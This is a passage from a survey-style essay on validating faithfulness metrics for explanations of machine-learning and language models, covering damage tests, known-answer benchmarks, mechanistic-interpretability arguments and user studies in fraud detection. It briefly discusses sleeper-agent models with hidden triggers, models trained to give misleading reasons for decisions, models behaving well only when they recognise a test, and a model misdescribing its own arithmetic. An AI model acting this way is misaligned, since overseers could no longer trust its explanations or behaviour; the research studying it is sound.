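Max-sensitivity and R² both detected damage more than 95% of the time, but their rankings of the explainers were almost unrelated. Faithfulness correlation agreed only moderately with R², and infidelity, which failed on shuffled explanations, agreed with R² nearly as well. If two metrics rank explainers differently, at most one can be right about which is most faithful, so passing the damage test is not enough to justify using a metric to choose the most faithful explainer.

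Faithfulness correlation's results also depended heavily on the test. It ranked first of six in the damage test and last of ten in MetaQuantus. The damage test used tables with at most 57 columns, while MetaQuantus used photographs with many thousands of pixels, and a random sample of features covers a small table much better than a photograph. The damage test also requires only that the metric score the original above the copy, while MetaQuantus requires in addition that its ranking of explainers stay stable under trivial noise. An evaluator choosing a metric for medical images would have to decide which result was more relevant.

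### Known answers about language models

The damage test works only on numerical explanations. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava (2025) edited facts stored in a language model so that they knew which of two written explanations was more faithful. Suppose an edit makes a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model now answers yes when asked whether the tower and the Colosseum are in the same city. The explanation "both are in Rome" is faithful, while "both are in Paris" supports the same answer but does not match the edited fact. A metric's causal diagnosticity is the share of such pairs in which it gives the faithful explanation the higher score.

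The results varied with the task and the model, but metrics with a continuous score generally did better than pass-or-fail metrics. This fits the complaint by Siegel and colleagues that counting only changed answers throws away information. The method depends on the edit working as intended, and the model might instead reach the new answer without using the edited fact.

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, tested metrics for the reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. If this reasoning is faithful, the answer should depend on it, and two of the metrics measure this dependence. The first measures how much the probabilities of the model's answers change when the reasoning is hidden from it. The second uses gradients to measure how much of the answer's sensitivity is to the words of the reasoning rather than the words of the question. A third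 metric measures how uncertain a different model is about the answer when it sees only the reasoning.

To get a known ranking, they gave two models, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B, difficult science questions with a hint that pointed to an answer. They kept the cases in which the hint changed the model's answer and had four other language models judge whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence. Qwen's reasoning acknowledged it in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek's in 54.3%, so a good metric should rate Qwen as more faithful. The gradient and uncertainty metrics did. The metric based on hiding the reasoning rated DeepSeek as more faithful, by a statistically significant margin, because hiding the reasoning changed DeepSeek's answers more than Qwen's.

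This is good evidence against relying on the hiding metric alone, but only weak evidence for the others. Two models can be ranked in only two ways, so a worthless metric would rank them correctly half the time. Statistical significance does not help much, because the models differ in many ways, and a metric that tracked any of those differences could separate them significantly. The answer key is also a proxy, since the judges looked only for an acknowledgement of the hint.

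In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) obtained a much larger set of known answers by experiment. Their system, CHIVE, runs a language model on real users' prompts, looks for surprising behaviour and edits the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B was explaining code that contained the function randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 attempts, it said that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when the true range is 2 to 11. After CHIVE renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 attempts, so the original names had caused most of the errors.

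CHIVE also generates an explanation of each behaviour, but Karvonen and colleagues do not treat these explanations as correct, because many are probably incomplete or partly wrong. The answer key contains only the results of the edits. A claim that an edit changes a behaviour counts as true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it changed it by 15 points or less. The false claims are hard to spot because each describes an edit that looked promising enough for CHIVE to test.

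They used these claims to test three tools that describe a language model's internal activations. An AI agent read the original conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true, with or without help from a tool. None of the tools improved its predictions for either of the two models studied. Replacing the agent with one from another company did not change the result, and neither did an overnight search for better prompts and settings.

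### Whether success carries over

The main objection to known-answer tests is that the cases with known answers may differ from the others in the respects that matter. Scales that are right about a one-kilogram test weight will be right about a one-kilogram bag of flour, because gravity acts on both in the same way. No comparable law connects a decision tree that counts shapes with a large neural network, or random noise with the mistakes that explainers make.

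The three tools in the CHIVE study had all helped in earlier tests, in which researchers trained a model to have a hidden quirk, such as keeping a secret word, and asked an investigator to find it. According to Karvonen and colleagues, a planted quirk often shows up in the activations as a concept that is absent from the prompt, so the investigator only has to look for something out of place. When a behaviour arises naturally, its cause is usually in the prompt already, and the investigator needs to know which part of the prompt led to which behaviour. One of the tools stated such a link for only 0.6% of the true claims. Karvonen and colleagues also cite a method by Peter Hase and Christopher Potts for training models to reason more faithfully, which gained 35 percentage points on questions with planted hints but only 2 on a more general set.

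A metric can pass a damage test and still fail to distinguish a true explanation from a false one. For example, suppose one explanation cites income, the other cites postcode, and the two features match for every applicant. If an evaluator damages either explanation by shuffling it among the applicants, its consistency falls from 1.0 to about 0.5. Consistency therefore detects the damage every time, but it gives both undamaged explanations the same score, even though only one is true.

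Selbæk and Hammer reply that the test is most conclusive when a metric fails. A metric that scores a shuffled explanation above the intact one is not measuring faithfulness. This seems right if the intact explanation is sound, and it is enough to rule out treating sparseness or complexity as a sign of faithfulness. The result for infidelity is narrower, because they ran that metric with random changes of 0.2 standard deviations, and it might have detected the shuffling with larger changes.

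The damage test needs no correct explanation, so a lender could also run it on its own model and applicants. The lender would then not need to assume that a metric that works on one model also works on another. It would still need to assume that a metric that detects random damage also detects realistic mistakes. Making the damage realistic enough to fool an expert doesn't solve this, because the effect of such damage is usually unknown. For example, swapping the curves for income and postcode would imitate a real error, but if nobody knows which feature the model uses, nobody knows whether the swap made the explanation worse or better. Random damage avoids this problem because almost any random change makes a good explanation worse.

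Another way to narrow the gap is to use transparent models that perform real tasks. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) trained ten models on health-survey records from 442,067 people to identify who had had a heart attack. One was a glass-box model, which adds up readable effects of single features and pairs of features. It scored 0.843 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the best of the others scored 0.844. Its predictions correlated at about 0.99 with those of the tree-based models. The researchers could therefore compare the output of SHAP and LIME with exact feature importances from a model about as accurate as the best of the others.

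This is far more realistic than counting shapes, but the importances are averages over the whole population, so they cannot be used to check the explanation for one patient. Similar predictions also do not prove that the opaque models reason as the glass-box model does. If a readable model performs as well as the opaque ones, a hospital can use it instead. This kind of calibration is unavailable where no readable model performs as well, as with language models, and those are the cases that most need a trustworthy metric.

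Karvonen and colleagues accept that their benchmark is a proxy, since anyone who can run the model can edit a prompt and see the effect without a tool to predict it. They argue that this is largely unavoidable, because explanations are most valuable where nothing else can check them, and in those cases nobody can measure how good they are. The best available substitute is a set of checkable questions of the same form, about why a model did something unusual. Success on these questions gives some reason to trust a tool on questions that can't be checked. Failure is a bad sign, because the uncheckable cases are probably harder.

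Passing such tests gives more reason to trust a metric the more the checkable causes resemble the uncheckable ones. CHIVE's questions cover behaviour that changes when someone edits a particular part of the prompt. The researchers removed cases with confounded edits or unstable behaviour, although keeping them did not alter the main findings. Developers also want to know, for example, whether a model behaved well only because it recognised that it was being tested, without mentioning this in its answer. There may be no edit that prevents this recognition and leaves everything else in the prompt the same.

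## The view that outputs alone cannot show how a model reasons

CHIVE's questions were about what a model would do if someone edited its prompt, which an experiment can answer. Developers may also want to know how a model works out its answers. Some researchers argue that no experiment on inputs and outputs can settle this, because two models can behave identically but work differently. If they are right, a metric could pass every known-answer test about behaviour without measuring faithfulness, which Jacovi and Goldberg define in terms of the model's reasoning process.

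### Two lenders with identical decisions

Return to the lender whose program approves exactly the applicants with high incomes. Suppose a second lender's program uses a stored table instead:

| Income | Postcode | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| High | North | Approve |
| High | South | Approve |
| Low | North | Refuse |
| Low | South | Refuse |

The first program checks the applicant's income and never reads the postcode. The second reads both, finds the matching row and returns the decision stored there. Both lenders give their applicants the same explanation: "the program checked your income and did not look at your postcode". The argument from equal behaviour then runs as follows:

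1. The two programs return the same decision for every possible input.
2. A metric that uses only inputs, outputs and the explanation has the same data for both lenders, so it must give the explanation the same score for both.
3. The explanation is true of the first program and false of the second.
4. A measure of faithfulness to the process would score the explanation higher for the first program.
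5. So a metric that uses only outputs does not measure faithfulness to the process.

In the earlier example, income and postcode matched for every recorded applicant, but an evaluator could still submit a record in which they differed. Here, the programs give the same output for each of the four possible inputs, so further queries cannot distinguish them.

According to this argument, models with the same predictions need not reason in the same way. This contradicts half of the assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg found behind existing practice. They point out that, under that assumption, an explainer is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for models that make the same decisions. Researchers have produced such counterexamples to an explainer's faithfulness by training one model to mimic another's predictions while yielding different explanations. The standard is odd because an explainer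 that correctly reported a rule for one lender and a table for the other would fail it.

### Networks that add in different ways

Something similar happens in real neural networks. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) studied small networks trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a 12-hour clock, where 8 + 6 = 2. Some networks learn an algorithm called Clock. As *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) describes it, the network turns each number into a rotation, adds the two rotations, then rotates back by each possible answer to score it. Other networks with a similar structure learn a different algorithm, called Pizza, and often run several imperfect copies of it in parallel.

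The explanation "it adds the two rotations" is true of some networks and false of others that give the same sums. Someone who saw only the final answers could not tell which kind they had. But the exact scores behind those answers might differ, and the argument from equal behaviour applies in full only when the networks match on everything the metric uses.

Whether the two kinds of network use different processes also depends on how abstractly those processes are described. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) found that both follow the same algorithm at a more abstract level. Each group of neurons responds to numbers at roughly regular intervals, and the network combines groups with different spacings to single out the answer. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) makes the general point that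 a circuit, the part of a network that performs a task, has different interpretations at different levels of abstraction. At one extreme, the whole circuit counts as an interpretation of itself, which is accurate but useless. Even with full access to the network, an evaluator therefore has to choose a level of description before scoring an explanation of the process.

### Function and process

An explanation can correctly describe which output a model gives for each input and still be wrong about how the model computes it. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls accuracy about outputs "behavioural faithfulness" and accuracy about the process "explanatory faithfulness". *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) uses the same terms and notes that post-hoc methods typically aim for behavioural faithfulness.

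Many explanations describe only the function a model computes. "With a high income, you would have been approved" is true of both lenders, and so is the rule "low income means refusal". For attributions, Sundararajan and colleagues made this a requirement. Their axiom of implementation invariance requires that networks computing the same function get the same attributions. A network with more parameters than it needs can compute the same function with different parameter values, depending on how training began, and they think attributions should not vary for that reason.

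Gradients satisfy the axiom because, by the chain rule, the slope of the output with respect to an input is the same whichever intermediate steps one uses to calculate it. DeepLIFT and a related method, layer-wise relevance propagation, violate it because they pass credit back through the layers using finite differences, for which the chain rule does not hold in general. Violating the axiom doesn't make these methods explanations of the process, because they still return one number per input feature and don't describe any steps.

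Written explanations often mix the two kinds of claim. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) defines a reasoning process as the inputs and the operation applied to them, and states that a faithful written explanation should convey both. Even what counts as an input is ambiguous for the second lender, whose program reads the postcode every time although it never affects the decision. The American rule that lenders must report the factors "actually considered or scored" could be read as including the postcode or excluding it.

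Which kind of accuracy matters depends on what someone wants to do. A refused applicant who wants to know what to change needs to know only the function. An engineer who wants to predict what will happen when the lender expands into a third postcode area needs to know the process, because the income rule will handle the new applicants but the table has no row for them.

### Answers and explanations that fit together

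Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, use a version of the argument to criticize tests of language models. Most of these tests, including the word-insertion test, edit the input and check whether the model's answer and explanation still fit together. Parcalabescu and Frank call this property self-consistency. They consider it necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, because a model might produce its answers and explanations through separate internal pathways that share no parameters.

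Addition may be an example. According to a popular account, ByteByteGo's *How Anthropic’s Claude Thinks*, the language model Claude adds numbers by running approximate calculations in parallel, but when asked how it did the sum, it describes the schoolbook method of carrying digits. Carrying digits also gives the right total, so the explanation fits every correct answer the model gives.

Parcalabescu and Frank also worry about "sleeper agents", models that behave well until a hidden trigger appears. A model that has been consistent so far may not have been tested with the edit that exposes it. They compare behavioural tests to police questioning that may take hours, and a test of the model's internals to a lie detector. This problem differs from that of the two lenders because a sleeper agent does eventually behave differently, so enough queries would reveal it, although nobody can try every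 prompt.

Their own measure, CC-SHAP, compares the parts of the input that influenced the answer with the parts that influenced the explanation. It has four steps:

1. Use SHAP to calculate how much each word of the input contributed to the answer.
2. Divide each contribution by the total size of all the contributions, so that different outputs are comparable.
3. Do the same for every word of the explanation, and average the results.
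4. Compare the two lists of shares.

If aⱼ is the share of input word j in the answer and eⱼ is its share in the explanation, the score is the cosine similarity of the lists:

CC-SHAP = Σ aⱼeⱼ / ( √Σ aⱼ² × √Σ eⱼ² )

The CC-SHAP score runs from −1 to 1, and 1 means that the words' shares are in the same proportions in the answer and the explanation. If a question's three words have shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in the answer but 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 in the explanation, the score is 0.21 / 0.46, or about 0.46.

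Parcalabescu and Frank argue that this brings them closer to the model's inner workings, but accept that CC-SHAP also measures only self-consistency. SHAP uses only the model's output probabilities, so two models with identical probabilities would get identical scores. The measure can also penalise honest explanations. The explanation "I ignored the postcode" draws on a word that had no influence on the answer, which lowers the score, while a false claim about how the model used the applicant's income might draw on a word that did influence the answer.

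They ran CC-SHAP and eight existing tests on 11 language models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task. The tests disagreed widely. For Llama 2 7B on sentence pairs, the share of explanations that passed ranged from 1% to 65%, depending on the test. Some tests apply to explanations written after the answer and others to reasoning written before it, but the share still ranged from 1% to 58% among the tests of reasoning alone.

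A test's design can determine its result, as it did for GPT-2, a much weaker model. On the same task, GPT-2 passed 100% of the time when the test added a suggested answer to the question, and 0% of the time when the test cut its reasoning short. Its answers hardly changed whatever was edited. An unchanged answer counts as a sign of faithfulness in the first test, but as a sign that the reasoning made no difference in the second.

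Because the tests disagree, they can't all be treated as measures of one quantity, but some of them may still measure something about faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* suggests that different tests may capture different aspects of faithfulness, since they rest on different assumptions.

### What an intervention reveals

Siegel and colleagues, who improved the word-insertion test, defend calling it a test of faithfulness. They argue that if changing part of an input shifts the model's output probabilities, the evaluator has learned that the model's true reasoning process depends on that part in this context.

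This is right about both lenders. Switching an applicant's income reverses the decision whether the program uses the rule or the table, so income plays a part in both processes, and an explanation that omits it would be incomplete. But the experiment cannot show how either program uses the income figure. A change that has no effect also doesn't show that the program ignored the feature, since the table program reads every postcode even when changing it leaves the decision the same. An intervention can therefore establish part of a process explanation, but the equal-behaviour argument shows that it cannot establish all of it.

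Siegel and colleagues add that looking inside a model does not make a test reliable. They answer the lie-detector comparison by citing Contrast Consistent Search, a method that used a model's internal activations to detect when it gave an answer it "knows" is untrue. Later work found that the method often picked up features unrelated to knowledge. Siegel and colleagues expect a robust test of faithfulness may need to combine internal and external evidence.

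Some internal tests have the same problem as the example of the two lenders. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) discusses causal scrubbing, which replaces a network's internal values with others that a proposed interpretation treats as equivalent. If the interpretation is correct, the network's behaviour should stay the same. But the method cannot distinguish between two interpretations that have the same input-output behaviour but different internal steps. A similar test that swaps in values from other inputs has the same limitation.

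### How much internal access improves predictions

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) measured what access to a model's internals adds when the model's own explanations are truthful, absent or misleading. They trained 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, to make yes-or-no decisions about cars, films or violations of a safety policy. Each case has ten labelled fields, and each copy follows its own planted rule, a decision tree that uses one to four of those fields.

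A third of the copies also learned to state the true reason for each decision. Another third learned to give a false reason that cites only fields outside the rule, and the rest learned no explanations. In one example, the truthful model says it answered yes because oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is high, while the misleading one cites an unauthorised user, a complex request and a low trust score.

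An AI agent received ten cases with the model's decisions and tried to work out the rule, which another AI model then applied to 90 new cases. In some runs, the agent also received the model's stated reasons or the output of one tool that reads its internals. Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on how much such a tool can help:

gain in best possible accuracy ≤ √( ½ × I(Y; W | D, V, X) )

Here D is the set of known decisions, V is the model's explanation, X is a new case, Y is the model's decision on it and W is the tool's output. I is the information W adds about Y beyond D, V and X. If this information is 0.02 nats, a unit based on natural logarithms, accuracy can rise by at most 10 percentage points. If the explanation already reveals the rule, or the known decisions cover every possible case, the gain is zero. The limit applies to an ideal predictor, so a tool could help a real agent more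 by making information the agent already had easier to use.

The table shows the average percentage of new decisions predicted correctly.

| What the agent received | No explanations | Truthful | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions only | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Decisions and stated reasons | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Decisions and gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Decisions and relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
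| Decisions and circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Truthful stated reasons helped more than any internal tool, and misleading ones did slight harm. When the stated reasons were absent or misleading, relevance patching, a gradient-based method, helped most. Circuit tracing, which Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues used to study Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), gave no reliable benefit. Neither did two methods that read the model's internal representations directly.

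Zhong and colleagues traced the difference between the tools to what their scores depended on. For relevance patching, whether a field was part of the rule accounted for more than half of the variation in scores. For one of the unhelpful methods, which field it was accounted for nearly half of the variation, and whether the rule used it accounted for only about 2%.

Internal access helped most when the agent had few known decisions to work from. With three known decisions instead of ten, relevance patching raised accuracy by about 10 points in the models without truthful explanations, and this advantage shrank as the number of decisions grew. With ten, a simple program did almost as well without access to the model's internals. It assumed that the rule was a decision tree and took a vote among trees that fitted the known decisions, scoring 78.5% on the misleading models against 78.7% for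 relevance patching. Knowing the kind of rule was nearly as useful as the best internal tool, although an auditor of a real model would not usually know this.

The gain was larger for identifying the fields in the rule. On a score that penalizes both naming wrong fields and missing correct ones, relevance patching reached 78.4% for models without explanations, against 61.6% for decisions alone. The agent often found the right fields but not the exact thresholds.

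These results concern only which function the model computes. The agent succeeds if it predicts the model's decisions, so a model that had memorised a table of the tree's outputs would count the same as one that worked through the tree. Zhong and colleagues do not claim that their models store explicit decision trees. They also acknowledge that the models are small, the rules are artificial and the agent cannot choose its own queries. Most internal tools still failed, which they find worrying because real audits are likely to be harder.

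### Removing the concepts behind an answer

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, a paper from September 2026, intervene on the process itself. They ask whether the step-by-step reasoning that a language model writes, often called its chain of thought, engages the same internal concepts as an answer it gives without reasoning. The test works like this:

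1. The model answers a question directly, and the researchers record its internal activations at the point where it gives the answer.
2. The model writes out its reasoning and then answers, and they record the activations at the same point.
3. A sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations into simpler features, lists the features active in each run. The researchers treat these features as concepts.
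4. They remove the concepts common to both runs from the direct run, and measure how far the probability of the model's answer falls.

Δp = P(answer) − P(answer without the shared concepts)

A large Δp means that the direct answer depended on concepts that were also active after the reasoning. To test whether removing any concepts would have the same effect, Wang and colleagues removed an equal number of random concepts that the runs did not share, and the probability hardly changed. Removing the same number of the most strongly active concepts had only slightly more effect than removing the shared ones.

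They tested five models on four sets of questions. Averaged across each network's layers, Δp on easy science questions was 0.92 for Qwen3-8B and 0.37 for Llama 3.1 8B. On mathematical word problems, it was 0.17 and 0.04, respectively. These differences do not necessarily reflect faithfulness, because the probability of an answer cannot fall by more than its starting value. A model that is unsure of its direct answer will therefore get a low Δp whatever concepts it used.

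Counting shared concepts would have been a poor substitute for removing them. Cases with above-median similarity between the two runs had an above-median Δp only 8% more often than cases in general. Finding matching concepts inside a model is therefore weak evidence that those concepts produced the answer.

Some shared concepts may also have little to do with the content of the reasoning. When Wang and colleagues excluded concepts that appeared in more than 90% of questions, most of the effect usually remained. But for Llama 3.1 8B on logic questions, Δp fell from 0.20 to 0.06, so much of the original effect in that case came from these common concepts.

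Unlike a metric computed from outputs, this test could give different results for two models that behave identically. But it doesn't check whether the written reasoning is true. Δp depends on which concepts are active after the model has written its reasoning, and the researchers never score the statements in the text against those concepts. In individual cases, they found concepts that strongly affected the answer but did not appear in the reasoning, and statements in the reasoning that matched none of the most active concepts. They describe Δp as a measure of whether two routes to an answer share important features, and do not claim to have settled how to measure faithfulness.

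Wang and colleagues also compared Δp with other metrics for one model on the logic questions. Δp had correlations of about 0.10 with tests that edit the written reasoning, 0.25 with one that makes the model unlearn the knowledge in each step, and 0.30 with one that traces internal circuits. They interpret these low correlations as a sign that the metrics measure complementary aspects of faithfulness. Without a known correct explanation, though, the correlations could be just as low because some of the metrics don't measure faithfulness at all.

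## The view that explanation metrics are justified by usefulness

On the usefulness view, a metric is worth using if explanations that score well on it help people do a particular job. When two metrics disagree and nobody knows the correct explanation, it is hard to tell which metric is wrong, but it is often easier to find out whether the explanation helped someone. For example, a bank eventually learns which payments were fraudulent, so it can check whether its analysts made better decisions with explanations than without them.

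### Stability and sparsity as hypotheses

*Position*, a paper by Michal Moshkovitz, Suraj Srinivas, Lesia Semenova and colleagues for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, argues that explanation metrics are justified by their usefulness. It treats the value of stability and sparsity as a hypothesis that may be true for one task and false for another. For example, a loan officer with two minutes per application may decide better with a list of three features than with a list of thirty, while an engineer looking for a bug may need the thirtieth feature.

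The paper proposes "task-grounded objective evaluation", which means using an automatic metric only after showing that it predicts people's performance on a named task. For sparsity and loan decisions, this might work as follows:

1. Specify who makes the decisions and what counts as a good one.
2. Give loan officers explanations that differ in sparsity, and record how well they decide.
3. Check whether they decide better with the sparser explanations.
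4. If they do, use sparsity to screen new explainers for this job, and still run some studies with people.

A good sparsity score would then be evidence that an explainer suits loan officers, but not that it suits engineers. The second step has to measure people's decisions rather than their opinions, because people may like a fluent explanation that is false.

The paper does not validate any metric this way, but it gives evidence that such attempts are rare. The language model Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences, mostly from 2023 and 2024. According to its answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method and 56% claimed to test faithfulness, but only 11% formally defined what their explanations should achieve, and only 11% included a user study. The researchers checked 25 of the answers by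 hand and agreed with 88% of them. This is a small check, but it is probably enough for differences this large.

They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used post-hoc explanations, most of them academics. Of these, 44.1% said they had not known how to check an explanation's quality, and only 35.3% had used a quantitative metric. The paper concludes that practitioners ignore metrics because nobody has shown that the scores matter for their work. That may be right, but the survey did not ask why respondents had not used metrics. About three quarters of respondents also said that explanations had helped moderately or significantly, which is hard to interpret when so many did not know how to check the explanations' quality.

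### How much an explanation could add

Before testing a metric against a task, an evaluator should check that explanations could make a difference to that task at all. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, show how to calculate this. In their example, a doctor decides whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy that finds disease is worth 1, an unnecessary one is worth 0, and not doing one is worth 0.5. They compare two averages:

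- R_∅ is the best average payoff for a doctor who knows only how common the disease is.
- R_X is the best average payoff for a doctor who also makes perfect use of each patient's record.

Suppose 40% of patients have the disease. A doctor who knows only this should never order a biopsy, because ordering one scores 0.4 on average and not ordering one scores 0.5, so R_∅ is 0.5. Now suppose the X-rays divide the patients into two equal groups, in which 70% and 10% have the disease. The doctor should order biopsies for the first group only, and R_X is (0.7 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.6. The difference, 0.1, is the most anyone could gain by using the X-rays better. With real hospital records, Guo and colleagues estimated a difference of about 0.12.

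They also prove that an explanation cannot help the ideal doctor. The explainer computes it from the record and the model's prediction, so it contains no information about the patient that the record lacks. An explanation can help real doctors only by drawing out information they would otherwise miss. If they miss little, a study will find no benefit, however good the explanation is.

Studies often find that explanations don't improve people's decisions. Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of people making decisions with AI. About half of the studies provided explanations, and the meta-analysis found no significant improvement from them. This is a problem for task-grounded evaluation as well as for explainers, because if no explanation affects how well people do, there are no differences in usefulness for a metric to predict.

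### Three studies of fraud detection

Fraud detection is one of the few areas where researchers have repeatedly tested explanations on a real job. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) argued that an explanation's fidelity and robustness reveal little about its practical benefit. They asked three professional analysts to judge online purchases, half of which were fraudulent. The analysts were right 62.0% of the time with the transaction data alone and 51.0% when they also saw a model's risk score. Adding an explanation of the score raised their accuracy to between 56.5% and 59.7%, depending on the explainer, but the improvement over the score alone was not statistically significant.

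In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) repeated the study with the same analysts under more realistic conditions. Only about 15% of the purchases were fraudulent, and analysts could refer doubtful cases to a senior colleague. The researchers also measured how much money the decisions earned, as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned. They counted a missed fraud as a loss of three times the purchase price and a wrongly blocked purchase as a loss of 0.8 times the price. Two groups of purchases came with fake explanations, which named either random features or irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the transaction's timestamp.

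| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Accuracy | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 79 |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 51 |
| Data, score and SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 67 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 66 |
| Data, score and LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 58 |
| Data, score and random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 56 |
| Data, score and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 81.2% | 62 |

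This time the score raised accuracy instead of lowering it. None of the real explanations significantly changed accuracy or the revenue lost, and the fake ones did about as well. The analysts still gave the highest confidence rating to more of their decisions with LIME (36%) than with the score alone (24%). There were only three analysts, and they saw the conditions in a fixed order, so by the end they may have learned to ignore the explanations.

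LIME had both the highest accuracy and the largest loss. These differences could be due to chance, but they show why naming a task is not enough to validate a metric. Accuracy gives equal weight to a missed fraud and a blocked customer, so a metric that predicted accuracy could favour an explainer that costs the shop money.

Neither study compared the analysts' results with scores from faithfulness metrics. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) came closer in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, which tested eight versions of the calculation behind SHAP that differ in what they substitute for a missing feature. Thirty-seven people, including five professional fraud analysts, reviewed 3,735 cases involving fraud, credit, income or maternal health. For each case, the participants saw a risk score and, except in a control condition, a chart of the four features with the largest attributions.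 They judged whether the case was risky and rated their confidence and the explanation's clarity.

None of the eight versions significantly changed accuracy, but three raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by about 50%. The metrics were a poor guide to clarity. Reviewers found both the version with the best deletion score and the version with the best insertion score less clear than average. The version they found clearest had one of the two lowest insertion scores. Across individual cases, no metric was positively associated with clarity or confidence, and sparser explanations were associated with lower confidence.

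Oliveira e Silva and colleagues conclude that standard metrics fail to predict how useful explanations are, but their evidence is narrower, because they compared the metrics with clarity and confidence, not with accuracy. Lower confidence may not even count against sparsity, since an explanation shouldn't make someone more confident if it doesn't make their decisions more accurate.

Other research suggests that ratings are an unreliable substitute for performance. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), users' satisfaction with an AI agent had almost no correlation with their errors in a later test (−0.07), although their ratings of the explanations' explanatory power correlated somewhat more strongly (−0.32). Metrics may not even predict the ratings. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) found only weak correlations between common metrics and people's ratings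 of counterfactual explanations, and combining several metrics did not reliably improve predictions of those ratings.

### Setting the correctness of an explanation

If a faithfulness metric fails to predict performance, either the metric is bad or faithfulness makes little difference to the task. Baer, Zhang and colleagues separated these possibilities in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) by controlling how correct the explanations were. They showed line graphs to 200 participants. A simulated AI had sorted the graphs into two classes, depending on whether one short stretch of the line contained a peak or a valley. The explanation was a highlighted region that overlapped with the correct stretch by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the participant's group. After 20 practice graphs with feedback, participants predicted the AI's answers for 20 more.

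| Correctness of explanation | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Guessing would give 50%. Correctness clearly mattered between 100% and 70%, but it made no meaningful difference between 70% and 55%, and the comparison of 85% with 100% was inconclusive. So even a perfect measure of correctness would predict performance over only part of its range. An explainer that improved from 55% to 70% would score much better without helping anyone in this experiment. However, the task was to predict a simulated AI rather than to do a real job, and the threshold might be different for other tasks.

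Baer and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Nguyen and colleagues with a more realistic task, in which people classified images with an AI's help. It found no relationship between metric scores and how well the people and the AI performed together. But people often succeeded with poor explanations, probably because they could recognise the images themselves. The line graphs prevented this, since nobody could tell which peak or valley mattered without the highlight.

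### When a false explanation helps

The main objection to judging explanations by usefulness is that a false one can be useful. In the lender example, the model approves everyone with a high income, 450 applicants from the north and 50 from the south. Suppose 2% of the approved northerners and 20% of the approved southerners will fail to repay, and a loan officer can review approvals before the money goes out. The true explanation, "high income", gives the officer no reason to re-examine anyone, so 9 northerners and 10 southerners default. The false explanation, "postcode", prompts the officer to re-examine the southerners. If the officer catches all 10 bad loans this way, only the 9 northerners default.

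The false explanation is better for this task because postcode helps predict repayment, even though the model never uses it. But an auditor who believed the explanation would wrongly report that the model uses people's postcodes.

*Position* replies that faithfulness is usually a separate requirement. An explanation presented as a description of a model has to be consistent with that model, however helpful it is. The paper allows an exception when someone only wants to know whether to rely on a particular output. It also argues that faithfulness is not enough. A counterfactual explanation might correctly tell an applicant that the model would have approved someone younger, but the applicant cannot act on that.

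This reply deals with the false explanation but limits what usefulness can justify. Performance on a task can show whether stability or sparsity is worth rewarding, but not whether a faithfulness metric works, because a metric that correctly scored "high income" above "postcode" would poorly predict how many bad loans the officer catches. *Position* criticises researchers for improving faithfulness scores without checking that they correlate with usefulness. But if faithfulness is a separate requirement, a low correlation does not show that the metric is wrong about the model.

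An evaluator could instead choose a task in which only a true explanation helps, such as asking auditors to find out whether a model uses postcode. But to score their answers, the evaluator must already know whether the model uses it. Later events won't reveal this, as they can reveal to a bank which payments were fraudulent. Researchers could build a model with a known rule and test auditors on that, but this would be another known-answer test, and the result might not carry over to other models.

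### Why one score is not enough

Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* that no single score can represent both faithfulness and plausibility, because an explanation can be faithful to one model and unfaithful to another while being equally convincing in both cases. The same applies to how helpful an explanation seems and how helpful it is. They cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people preferred one decision aid but performed better with another.

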